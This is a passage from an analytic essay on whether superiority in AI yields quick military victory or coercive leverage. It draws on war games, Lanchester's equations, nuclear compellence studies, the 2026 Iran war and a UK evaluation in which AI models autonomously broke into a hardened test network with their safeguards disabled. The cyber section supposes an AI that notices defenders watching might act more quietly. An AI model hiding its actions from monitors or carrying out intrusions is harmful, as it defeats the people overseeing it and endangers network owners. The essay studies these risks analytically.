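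Leaders are more likely to believe an alarm if they already expect an attack. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of nights without one. If leaders think the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 1,000, an alarm should raise their estimate to only about 9 percent. If a crisis has convinced them the chance is 1 in 10, the same alarm should raise it to about 92 percent. Leaders who believed the enemy's AI had made a disarming strike possible would start with a higher estimate, so they would be more likely to act on a false alarm even if the warning system had not changed.

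AI could also improve how the United States processes and verifies information about a possible attack, as *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes. If AI cut the false alarm rate in the example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the estimated chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9 percent to about 50 percent. Each alarm would be more credible, but there would be only a tenth as many false alarms. This benefit depends on the AI not introducing errors that people trust too readily.

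Leaders who fear that an attack would kill them or cut their communications may delegate authority to fire. Delegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also lets more people, or a machine, start a war by mistake. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine how automating the decision to launch could make nuclear threats more credible. An enemy may doubt that a president would order retaliation after the country was lost. An automated system would launch regardless, but it would also do so after a false alarm that a person might have questioned.

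Use-or-lose pressure comes from the belief that missiles not fired soon will be destroyed. It would be strongest in a conventional war, when attacks on ordinary military targets could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A missile strike on an air-defence radar, for example, might also blind a nuclear warning system. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear-related sites and provoke retaliation, and says India attacked such a site during its 2025 war with Pakistan. A group of American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) said that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked.

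Uncertainty can also restrain the side under threat. The Modern War Institute's essay suggests that if neither side knows how well its own attack would work, both have less reason to strike first. This restraint would be weaker for a defender who thought that waiting meant losing everything than for one who expected some missiles to survive.

American and Chinese leaders have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a person could still act too quickly on a false alarm. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and called for further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Al Bayan reports that they announced nothing about AI in nuclear forces. Daryl Kimball, writing in Arms Control Today, proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders time to check a warning, but a government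 is unlikely to agree unless it believes enough of its weapons would survive an attack while it waited.

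## Whether better AI makes victory quick and decisive

Many wars carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, because the weaker side has no nuclear weapons or the stakes are too low to use them. The side with better AI would face fewer obstacles in such a war, but whether it could win quickly depends on what counts as victory. It could win most of its engagements, such as individual air battles, destroy the enemy's force, or end the war on its own terms. Ending the war on its own terms requires the enemy to accept them or to have no means of refusing. In Vietnam, American forces won most of their battles but failed to get the result their government wanted.

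### Four competitions in which intelligence is no longer scarce

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues published in January 2026, examines how AI would affect the fighting itself. It considers what happens once human brainpower no longer limits what an army can do, and every headquarters and weapon can have as much machine intelligence as it can use. This assumption is generous to AI, so any limits an army still faces under it are ones that smarter software alone would not remove.

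The study divides warfare into four basic contests and assesses each using theory, military history and cost estimates. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the findings:

| Competition | Expected effect of AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and quality | Favours quantity | Uncrewed weapons are cheap enough to buy in large numbers |
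| Hiding and finding | Hiding stays possible and may get easier | Software can coordinate decoys and false signals |
| Centralised and decentralised command | The present mixture survives | Headquarters and front-line units know different things |
| Cyber offence and defence | May shift towards defence | AI can write code with fewer flaws |

None of these findings suggests that a small, excellent force would win quickly. Burdette and his colleagues recommend that the US military use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them. They call their assessment preliminary.

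### Why 300 superb aircraft can lose to 950 cheap ones

The finding on quantity relies on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose two air forces have x and y aircraft, and every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If each aircraft on the first side destroys enemies at rate a, and each on the second side at rate b, the losses are

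dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax.

Therefore, ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle. The side that starts with the larger of ax² and by² will still have aircraft when the other has none, so a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

In the study's example, one air force has 300 autonomous fighters that are each nine times as good as an enemy aircraft. Its strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The enemy has 950 cheap aircraft, with a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins. It loses about 646 aircraft destroying all 300 fighters and has about 304 left. The better aircraft shoot down only a little over two enemies for each one they lose, because the nine-to-one ratio applies only when the numbers are equal.

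The factor of nine comes from a comparison of two fighter planes in 1945. According to ScienceBlog, Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter in service, was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D, but three times as many P-51Ds would have canceled the advantage. Burdette and his colleagues suspect that nine to one is about the largest advantage any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

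AI makes large numbers of aircraft more affordable because an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile, instead of flying it constantly for training. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If one state spent the same amount on robotic fighters as another spent on J-20s, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good as a robotic fighter to make up for being outnumbered.

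By this arithmetic, a state with better AI can gain more by using it to make weapons cheaper than by using it to make them better. Making every aircraft twice as good doubles a force's strength, but halving the price lets the state buy twice as many, which quadruples the force's strength. A rival with slightly worse AI and much larger factories could therefore win. The leading state could also benefit from the same arithmetic if it changed what it buys. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, suggest that large numbers of cheap, adaptable uncrewed systems could let the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces.

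The advantage disappears if the cheap aircraft become too expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* presents autonomous aircraft as an affordable alternative to crewed fighters but warns that their costs may also grow. If a crewed fighter cost 2.5 times as much as an autonomous aircraft, instead of 4.7 times as much, the money for 300 crewed fighters would buy 750 autonomous aircraft. Their strength would be 750 squared, or 562,500, too little to beat 300 aircraft that are nine times as good.

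### When numbers count for less

Lanchester's square law also assumes that the whole force fights at once. In practice, aircraft need runways, fuel and time to reach the battle. If the 950 cheap aircraft arrive in two waves of 475, the 300 better ones defeat both waves and have about 200 aircraft left. Basing is therefore as important as production. *No Dominant Strategy*, from the Washington research centre CSBA, models how basing affects the number of uncrewed American aircraft that could be in the air during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

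Numbers also count for less when each aircraft can fight only one enemy at a time. In a series of duels, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers, rather than by their square. The better force would then win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950.

A better force can also win by shooting without being shot at. Vernon points out in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that air combat is often very one-sided, and that the F-15 has 104 kills and no losses in air-to-air fighting. Many of the aircraft it shot down belonged to air forces with worse training and equipment, so the record does not refute a ceiling of nine to one between equals. But a state with a large lead in AI might not be fighting an equal. If its aircraft were 36 times as good, the enemy would need six times as many to match them. If the enemy could never find them, more aircraft might only mean more targets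 until the attacker ran out of missiles.

Superior weapons can also weaken an enemy without being fired. CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* calls this "virtual attrition". An enemy that fears a long-range missile may keep its refuelling aircraft hundreds of kilometres further from the battle, which reduces its air power just as losing some of its fighters would. Lanchester's equations omit this effect because they include only aircraft that are shot down.

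The square law therefore gives reason to doubt that a modest lead in quality will win a long battle of attrition, but it is much less useful for judging a lead that changes which side can see the other.

### Finding the enemy and commanding the force

Burdette and his colleagues expect the fog of war to persist despite AI, and perhaps to thicken. They think Geist's fog of war machine could move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate false radio traffic and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion. An earlier article in War on the Rocks describes how an army could add the telltale flaws of a deepfake to its genuine signals, so that enemy software trained to reject fakes would reject those signals too.

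Deception slows an attacker even if the attacker eventually finds everything. Suppose a defender has 50 missile batteries, and the attacker can strike 100 targets a day. Without decoys, the attacker can destroy all the batteries in half a day. If the defender adds 450 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from real batteries, the attacker needs five days, during which the defender can move the surviving batteries and put out more decoys.

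The study also points out that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. If three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections, and an eleventh vehicle makes the number 121 times larger. As with undecidability, this proves less than it seems to, because programs often find answers that are good enough. A simpler and stronger point, reported by ScienceBlog, is that even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it did not have.

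Missing information is also why the study expects mission command to survive. Even a brilliant AI would not by itself let a headquarters direct every soldier, or let a swarm of machines operate without a headquarters. A patrol might see that a bridge has collapsed, while the headquarters knows that a relief column is approaching by another road. AI would help both to think, but neither would know what the other knew unless they could communicate. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels 2026) advises the US military to presume that its connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

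### A hacking test without defenders

Cyber attackers have an advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect millions of lines of code. Burdette and his colleagues think AI could narrow this advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws. They add that defensive AI would become a target too, since an attacker who took over a network's AI monitor could reach everything it covered.

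Some of the most impressive results so far have been on the attacking side. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Until April, no model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network.

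GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

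The test had three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The institute turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was trying to stop them. The lack of a security team matters a great deal for predicting what a state could do, but the missing safeguards hardly matter, because a government could presumably obtain a version without them.

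*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks 2026) describes a recent exercise in which testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, got into the networks of both organisations they attacked. Staff at a water facility quickly noticed the intrusion, isolated it and blocked it. The other organisation, part of government, received alerts but failed to act on them. An attack that takes five hours gives competent defenders time to react, although an AI that knew they were watching might work more quietly or more quickly.

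A wartime attack also has to work at a chosen moment, often against many networks at once. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even if the rate were 95 percent, an attacker would have only about a 36 percent chance of disabling 20 networks at the same time, assuming independent results. Keeping a radar blind for a week while its engineers try to repair it is also a different task from breaking into a network.

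The result does support one part of the case for a decisive lead. One model failed every time, and later models from the same company always succeeded. China's estimated lag in hacking is four to seven months, about as long as AI took to go from breaking into a weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one. A lead of that length could therefore matter a good deal in cyber operations, at least until the rival caught up or repaired the flaws in its networks. In a war, a cyberattack would be most useful if it opened the way for another operation, such as an air raid, before the defenders recovered.

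### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran in a campaign the United States called Operation Epic Fury. They struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that uses AI to bring together intelligence and command, helped them do this. After a month they had hit 13,000 targets, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

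Maven drew on general-purpose AI as well as specialised software. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government also said in a court filing that it used xAI's Grok to enable strikes on Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools were helping American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

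The war is the closest thing so far to a test of a one-sided lead in military AI. Iran had nothing comparable to Maven and no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If better targeting were enough to win a war quickly, Iran should have lost quickly.

The opening strikes succeeded tactically and did great damage, but they did not destroy Iran's forces. Khamenei's son took over the country. O'Connor quotes Axios's sources as saying that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Software that finds targets faster is of little use to an army that has struck nearly everything on its list while the enemy keeps fighting.

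The political results were even worse. Turse (2026) judged that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals by June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, published by The Intercept, an outlet critical of the war. That month President Trump signed a deal at Versailles that allowed 60 days to end the war and agree on Iran's nuclear programme (WTOP News, *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring*, 2026). Before the end of June, the two sides resumed strikes on each other and then agreed to stop. By then America's Gulf allies had lost faith in its promise to protect them, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026).

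Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February that had paused the fighting but had not produced a lasting agreement. According to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026), an American naval blockade was in place in November and the talks had stalled, with each government waiting for the other to give way.

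After nine months the war was not over, so the United States could still get some of what it wanted, but any victory would not be quick. Iran could hold out without matching American AI as long as its government refused the terms and it had enough weapons to make tankers avoid a narrow strait.

### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that 123 children died.

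The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The unreleased Pentagon review reportedly also mentions cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. IBTimes UK put the AI system in its headline, but its summary lists reliance on Palantir's system as only one of three contributing factors. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

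According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the error began before any software processed the target, because the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. A human analyst who trusted the same record could have made the same mistake. In 1988, without any AI, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

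AI changes how many such records an army can act on and how long anyone has to question each one. If 50 teams had worked around the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, but reaching 13,000 meant striking more than 400 a day for the rest of the month. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, an army that strikes 4,000 targets will make four mistakes, and one that strikes 13,000 will make 13, even if its software introduces no errors.

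Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Software could also help prevent these mistakes, for example by comparing each record with recent images, but Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for such features.

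Minab also hurt the United States politically. In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations used American reliance on AI to portray the war as unlawful aggression.

### How much of this was due to AI

AI's contribution to the campaign is uncertain because there is no comparable campaign that used the same aircraft and missiles with older software. AI very probably helped planners choose and assign targets faster, especially after the first day, when they had used up many of the targets prepared beforehand. But the number of strikes also depended on the available aircraft, missiles and trained crews, which the United States had before Maven. The United States also bombed Iraq heavily in 1991 without modern AI.

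AI did not cause the stalemate either. O'Connor observes that overwhelming firepower and better technology had failed to bring decisive results in Korea and Vietnam. They also failed to do so in Iraq and Afghanistan, though the United States won quickly in Grenada and Panama in the 1980s. Much faster targeting did not change this pattern, which predates AI.

AI may have encouraged leaders to expect more than it could deliver. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Targeting systems are designed to produce as many valuable targets as possible, but they don't assess whether hitting more of them will make the enemy give in. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* similarly argues that a state that wins the AI race needs a theory of victory, meaning an account of how better AI will lead to the result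 it wants. Without one, it may get impressive capabilities with little benefit.

Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), by M. L. R. Smith, takes a view of judgement close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's but leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise strategic judgement itself. An AI capable of this might have warned in February that the list of targets would run out before Iran lost its willingness to fight, though a president might not have listened.

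The war also offers some evidence on Payne's fear that democracies will fight more readily when machines take the risks. American support for the war kept falling, and both Trump and his vice-president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections. But machines did not take all the risks, because many of the ships and bases within Iran's reach still had people on them.

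The war tested only a lead in military tools. A superintelligence might find a way to keep the strait open, disable every remaining missile or offer terms that Iran's leaders would accept.

### Ukraine and the speed of adaptation

Neither side in Ukraine has had a lead like the American one over Iran, and both have had years to learn. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2024) reports from a visit that year that both armies used drones heavily, but people piloted most of them remotely. These drones were useless without their radio links, so both armies jammed the links. Jamming gave each side a reason to build drones that could finish an attack on their own, or that trailed a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio.

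As CNAS and War Room found, this exchange of measures and countermeasures has kept drones from giving either side a decisive edge. How far that applies to a one-sided lead depends on how fast the leader can do damage and how fast its enemy can adapt. Suppose an army has 3,000 armoured vehicles and receives 50 new ones a month. A new type of drone destroys 100 a month for three months, until the army learns to jam it. The army has then lost 300 vehicles and received 150, so it still has 2,850 and can fight on.

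If the leader could introduce another such drone every three months, it would always have one that worked, but destroying the whole force would still take five years. A drone that destroyed 1,000 vehicles a month would destroy the force in a little over three months, about as long as the enemy needed to learn to counter it. Much better AI might both make drones deadlier and let the leader introduce new ones faster. The leader would still have to build the drones and get them to its units, and a long war would give its rivals time to copy them.

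Even the state that leads in AI can be slow to adopt it for military use. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the Pentagon would have to overcome to adopt AI as quickly as it wants to. Ukraine and Russia have had to adapt quickly because more of their soldiers die when they don't. An army with a large lead and no war to fight has less reason to hurry, and it could fail to notice until it is in battle that its enemy has learned more from other countries' wars.

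## Whether superiority lets a state coerce without fighting

If two governments agree about which of them would win a war, the weaker one has good reason to give way before any fighting starts. A state with far better AI might therefore get what it wants without going to war. But Iran was still rejecting American terms in November 2026, after months of strikes that it could not prevent. A stronger state's threats work only if the target believes that the state would carry them out and that giving in would bring safety.

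### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the closest historical case to a one-sided lead in AI, though the advantage was limited. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers, all at one base in New Mexico, could carry them.

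In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

Some Americans still wanted to act before the monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The government never adopted this as policy. President Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" in 1950. That year a policy review known as NSC-68 also rejected it on practical grounds, because an atomic attack would probably leave the Soviet Union able to dominate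 most of Europe and Asia. The matter had not seemed urgent either. In July 1949 American intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

The monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from challenging the United States. In June 1948, the Soviets cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where about two million people lived, to make the Western powers abandon their plans for a West German state or leave the city. The next month, the United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. None could carry an atomic bomb, though many people thought they could. The blockade lasted until May 1949 and failed mainly because Western aircraft kept the city supplied.

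Stalin had told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. Soviet spies had also reported on American bomb production, so he may have known how few bombs there were. The form of the blockade helped him too, because Soviet forces only had to keep the roads closed, while the Western powers had to choose whether to shoot their way through, leave, or find another route. A threat to destroy Moscow over a closed road would have been hard to believe.

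Soviet pilots harassed the transport planes but did not try to shoot them down, perhaps because they feared an atomic war. If so, the atomic monopoly worked as a deterrent even though it failed to compel. This is uncertain, because a country that had just lost some 27 million people had other reasons to avoid a war.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A country that leads in AI could still be deterred by a rival's other forces. China or Russia could answer an AI-enabled attack with nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union in 1948 could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe. The leader might also misjudge how long its advantage would last, as American intelligence did with the atomic monopoly in 1949.

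A lead in AI differs from the early American lead in nuclear weapons mainly because it might compound. The United States did not learn to design better bombs by having more of them, and having more did nothing to slow the Soviet project. Better AI might speed up AI research, so a leader could go from the equivalent of nine bombs to the equivalent of thousands before its rival had any. Even a lead that large might not give it much leverage over a nuclear power. In 1956 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it did not try to force Soviet troops out of Hungary.

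The kind of harm a state can threaten may matter more than the size of its lead. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the United States could have used atomic bombs to kill people until the Soviets reopened the roads, but not to open the roads directly. In a similar blockade, a state with very advanced AI might be able to shut down the guards' communications and escort a convoy through with robots. That threat would be more believable than a threat to destroy a city because the consequences of carrying it out would be much less severe.

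### Two studies with different answers

Political scientists have studied many cases to find out whether nuclear weapons help states make demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that the weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". In the same issue of *International Organization*, Matthew Kroenig found that states with nuclear superiority are more likely to win nuclear crises.

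| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 210 explicit threats from 1918 to 2001, by nuclear and non-nuclear states | Crises between nuclear states, giving 52 observations |
| **Comparison** | Nuclear states with non-nuclear ones | The side with more warheads with the side with fewer |
| **Success** | The target meets every demand and the threatening state uses no force | The state achieves its goals in the crisis |
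| **Finding** | Nuclear weapons bring no advantage | Superiority makes victory more likely |

Sechser and Fuhrmann give their fullest results in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for threats by other states. Nuclear states threatening non-nuclear targets succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. A statistical model that accounted for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors predicted success rates of 29 percent for nuclear states and 41 percent for the rest. That gap could be due to chance, so they conclude that nuclear weapons neither help nor hurt a threat's chances of success.

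Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion. Most demands concern something a state wants to have, such as territory or hostages, which a nuclear strike cannot seize and may destroy. A strike would also turn much of the world against the attacker, so it would make sense only if the attacker's survival were at stake, which is seldom the case for a state making demands.

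Kroenig starts from brinkmanship, in which both sides let the risk of nuclear war grow until one of them backs down. On this view, a superior state can accept a higher risk because nuclear war would be less terrible for it than for its opponent, even if it could not win one. In a simple version, a state that would gain V by winning the crisis and lose C in a nuclear war should accept a risk of war up to V/(V + C). If V is 10 for both sides, and C is 40 for the superior side and 90 for the inferior one, the superior side will accept a risk of 20 percent and the inferior side only 10 percent. But if the inferior side cares three times as much about the dispute, it will accept 25 percent and should win.

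In Kroenig's data, the side with more warheads won a little over half of the time and the side with fewer won about 15 percent of the time. The difference is large, but the 52 observations include each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and several pairs come from the same crisis. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the data and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter more than its size. They warned against strong conclusions even about this, because the sample is small and the results change with the choice of statistical model.

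### How the choice of cases and the meaning of success affect the result

*Standoffs* criticises the collection of crises that Kroenig used, because about 85 percent of its observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The collection lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though the United States had demanded nothing from Moscow.

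The definition of success also matters. In 1990 the United States and its allies told Iraq to leave Kuwait or face war, Iraq refused, and the coalition drove it out. Many studies count this as a coalition victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, which is the right choice when the question is whether a state can avoid fighting. They also tried looser definitions, counting a threat as successful if the target met only some of the demands or if fewer than 100 of its people died. Nuclear weapons still made no difference to whether threats succeeded.

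Their data have weaknesses too. Kroenig (2013) pointed out in an online debate that almost nothing in the published analysis predicted success except a show of force. In some of the additional analyses, weaker states did significantly better than stronger ones, which he thought so implausible that the data must be faulty. He reversed the ancient Athenians' remark that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. A reader replied that the Athenians made the original remark while threatening the island of Melos, which refused to submit. Athens then killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Kroenig agreed that the threat had failed.

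The small number of successes is a more serious problem. Only ten of the roughly 50 threats by nuclear states succeeded, and those ten come from seven crises, because *Standoffs* counts each member of a coalition separately. Five more successes would have raised the success rate from 20 to about 30 percent, almost the same as for other states. The first American threat in the lists dates from 1961, so they contain no evidence about what the United States could have achieved during its nuclear monopoly.

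### Demands that nobody had to make

Both studies can also mislead because governments choose when to make threats. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other side sees the balance of power and gives way without being threatened. The strong state threatens the 40 that hold out, and eight give in. A weak state with 100 disputes gets nothing without a threat, makes threats in the 30 cases where its chances look best, and succeeds in ten. The strong state's threats succeed 20 percent of the time and the weak state's 33 percent, but the strong state gets its way in 68 disputes and the weak state in ten.

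Strong states may also ask for more. If a strong state demands 80 percent of a disputed territory, a weaker one demands 30 percent, and each succeeds half the time, comparing their success rates makes superiority look worthless even though the strong state gains far more.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for such effects. A smaller share of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership (51 percent, against 72 percent for other states), so nuclear states do not seem to have picked especially difficult disputes. A model that estimated both when states make threats and when those threats succeed gave much the same results. These checks help, but they rely on rough measures of what was at stake, and nobody has a list of the demands that strong states never needed to make.

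Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser think the debate has neglected this problem. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and argued that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should improve the odds. Their newer article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, separates threats that arise out of a crisis from threats that take the target by surprise. A state that sees a crisis coming can drop out if it is too weak or cares too little. The states that stay in are fairly evenly matched, so the balance of power no longer predicts who will win. A state surprised by a threat has had no chance to drop out. A sudden breakthrough in AI could produce threats of the second kind, and most of the historical record may be a poor guide to them.

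The historical record is harder for supporters of nuclear superiority to explain than for its critics. A large nuclear advantage did not help the United States free its diplomats in Tehran in 1979 or get Osama bin Laden from Afghanistan in 2001, as it should have if it gave a state reliable leverage. Nuclear superiority also did not help the language models that played national leaders in simulated crises. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further and calls the theory behind nuclear superiority incoherent, which seems too strong because Kroenig's reasoning is consistent, even if the evidence for it is thin.

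Threats backed by conventional superiority may be better evidence about AI than nuclear threats are, because robots and cyberattacks, unlike nuclear weapons, could seize things or do limited damage. This evidence is not very encouraging for a state that leads in AI either. American threats failed against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990 and Afghanistan in 2001, and the United States went to war each time. Within about two months of attacking, its forces had toppled the governments of Panama and Afghanistan and driven Iraq's army from Kuwait, but the Taliban fought on and retook Afghanistan in 2021. A threat did work in Haiti in 1994, when the military rulers agreed to step down while American troops were in the air.

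A superior state can also take what it wants and then deter the other side from taking it back. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, describes the argument that nuclear weapons helped Russia do this in Ukraine by making its opponents fear escalation. A state that leads in AI might find seizing something easier than getting a government to hand it over, but it would be using force, even if few people died.

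### Showing a capability without losing it

For a threat to work, its target has to know about the capability behind it. Revealing a cyberattack capability, unlike revealing a tank, may make it useless, because the enemy may learn which flaw to repair. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare a secret weapon of this kind to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life after a nuclear attack but cannot deter one because the Soviet Union has not told anyone about it.

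During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret, so it could not use the advantage to pressure Moscow. When spies revealed the tracking, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of its advantage.

A small example shows why a state might prefer to attack. Two states dispute something worth 100, and a secret cyberattack would raise one state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 percent. Each side would lose 10 by fighting. A rival that doesn't know about the cyberattack will offer only about 50. If the state reveals the cyberattack, a reasonable deal is worth about 80 if the rival cannot repair the flaw, but only 50 if it can. Attacking without warning is worth 80 minus the 10 lost by fighting, or 70. The state therefore does better by revealing the cyberattack only if the chance of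 a repair is less than one in three. If each side would lose 30 by fighting, an attack would be worth only 50, and revealing would be at least as good whatever the chance of a repair.

Advantages that an opponent can easily undo are thus more useful for surprise attacks than for threats, at least when a state expects a war to do it little harm. This makes it less likely that a lead in AI would be obvious enough to make fighting unnecessary.

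States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, expect this when a state could replace the capability and when the adversary may be unable to respond. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly developed CANOPY WING, a way to interfere with Soviet command systems, and kept it secret because it had no substitute and the vulnerability seemed easy for the Soviet Union to fix. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted radio messages that exposed Soviet lies about the incident. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were slow to change their procedures.

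A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks this option makes the choice between concealing and revealing a weapon less stark than Green and Long suggest. He adds that forces may use a weapon badly if total secrecy keeps them from practising with it in realistic conditions.

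AI could make individual capabilities easier to replace. A state whose AI had found 20 separate ways into a rival's networks could reveal one as proof and keep the other 19. The rival might not know how many were left, and repairing one flaw would not stop the AI from looking for more. But a demonstration might also lead the rival to rebuild its whole system or disconnect it from outside networks, which could remove many of the other flaws at once.

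### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A recent case shows that a defender may need to know very little. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the mathematics underlying internet cryptography. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of all the affected algorithms.

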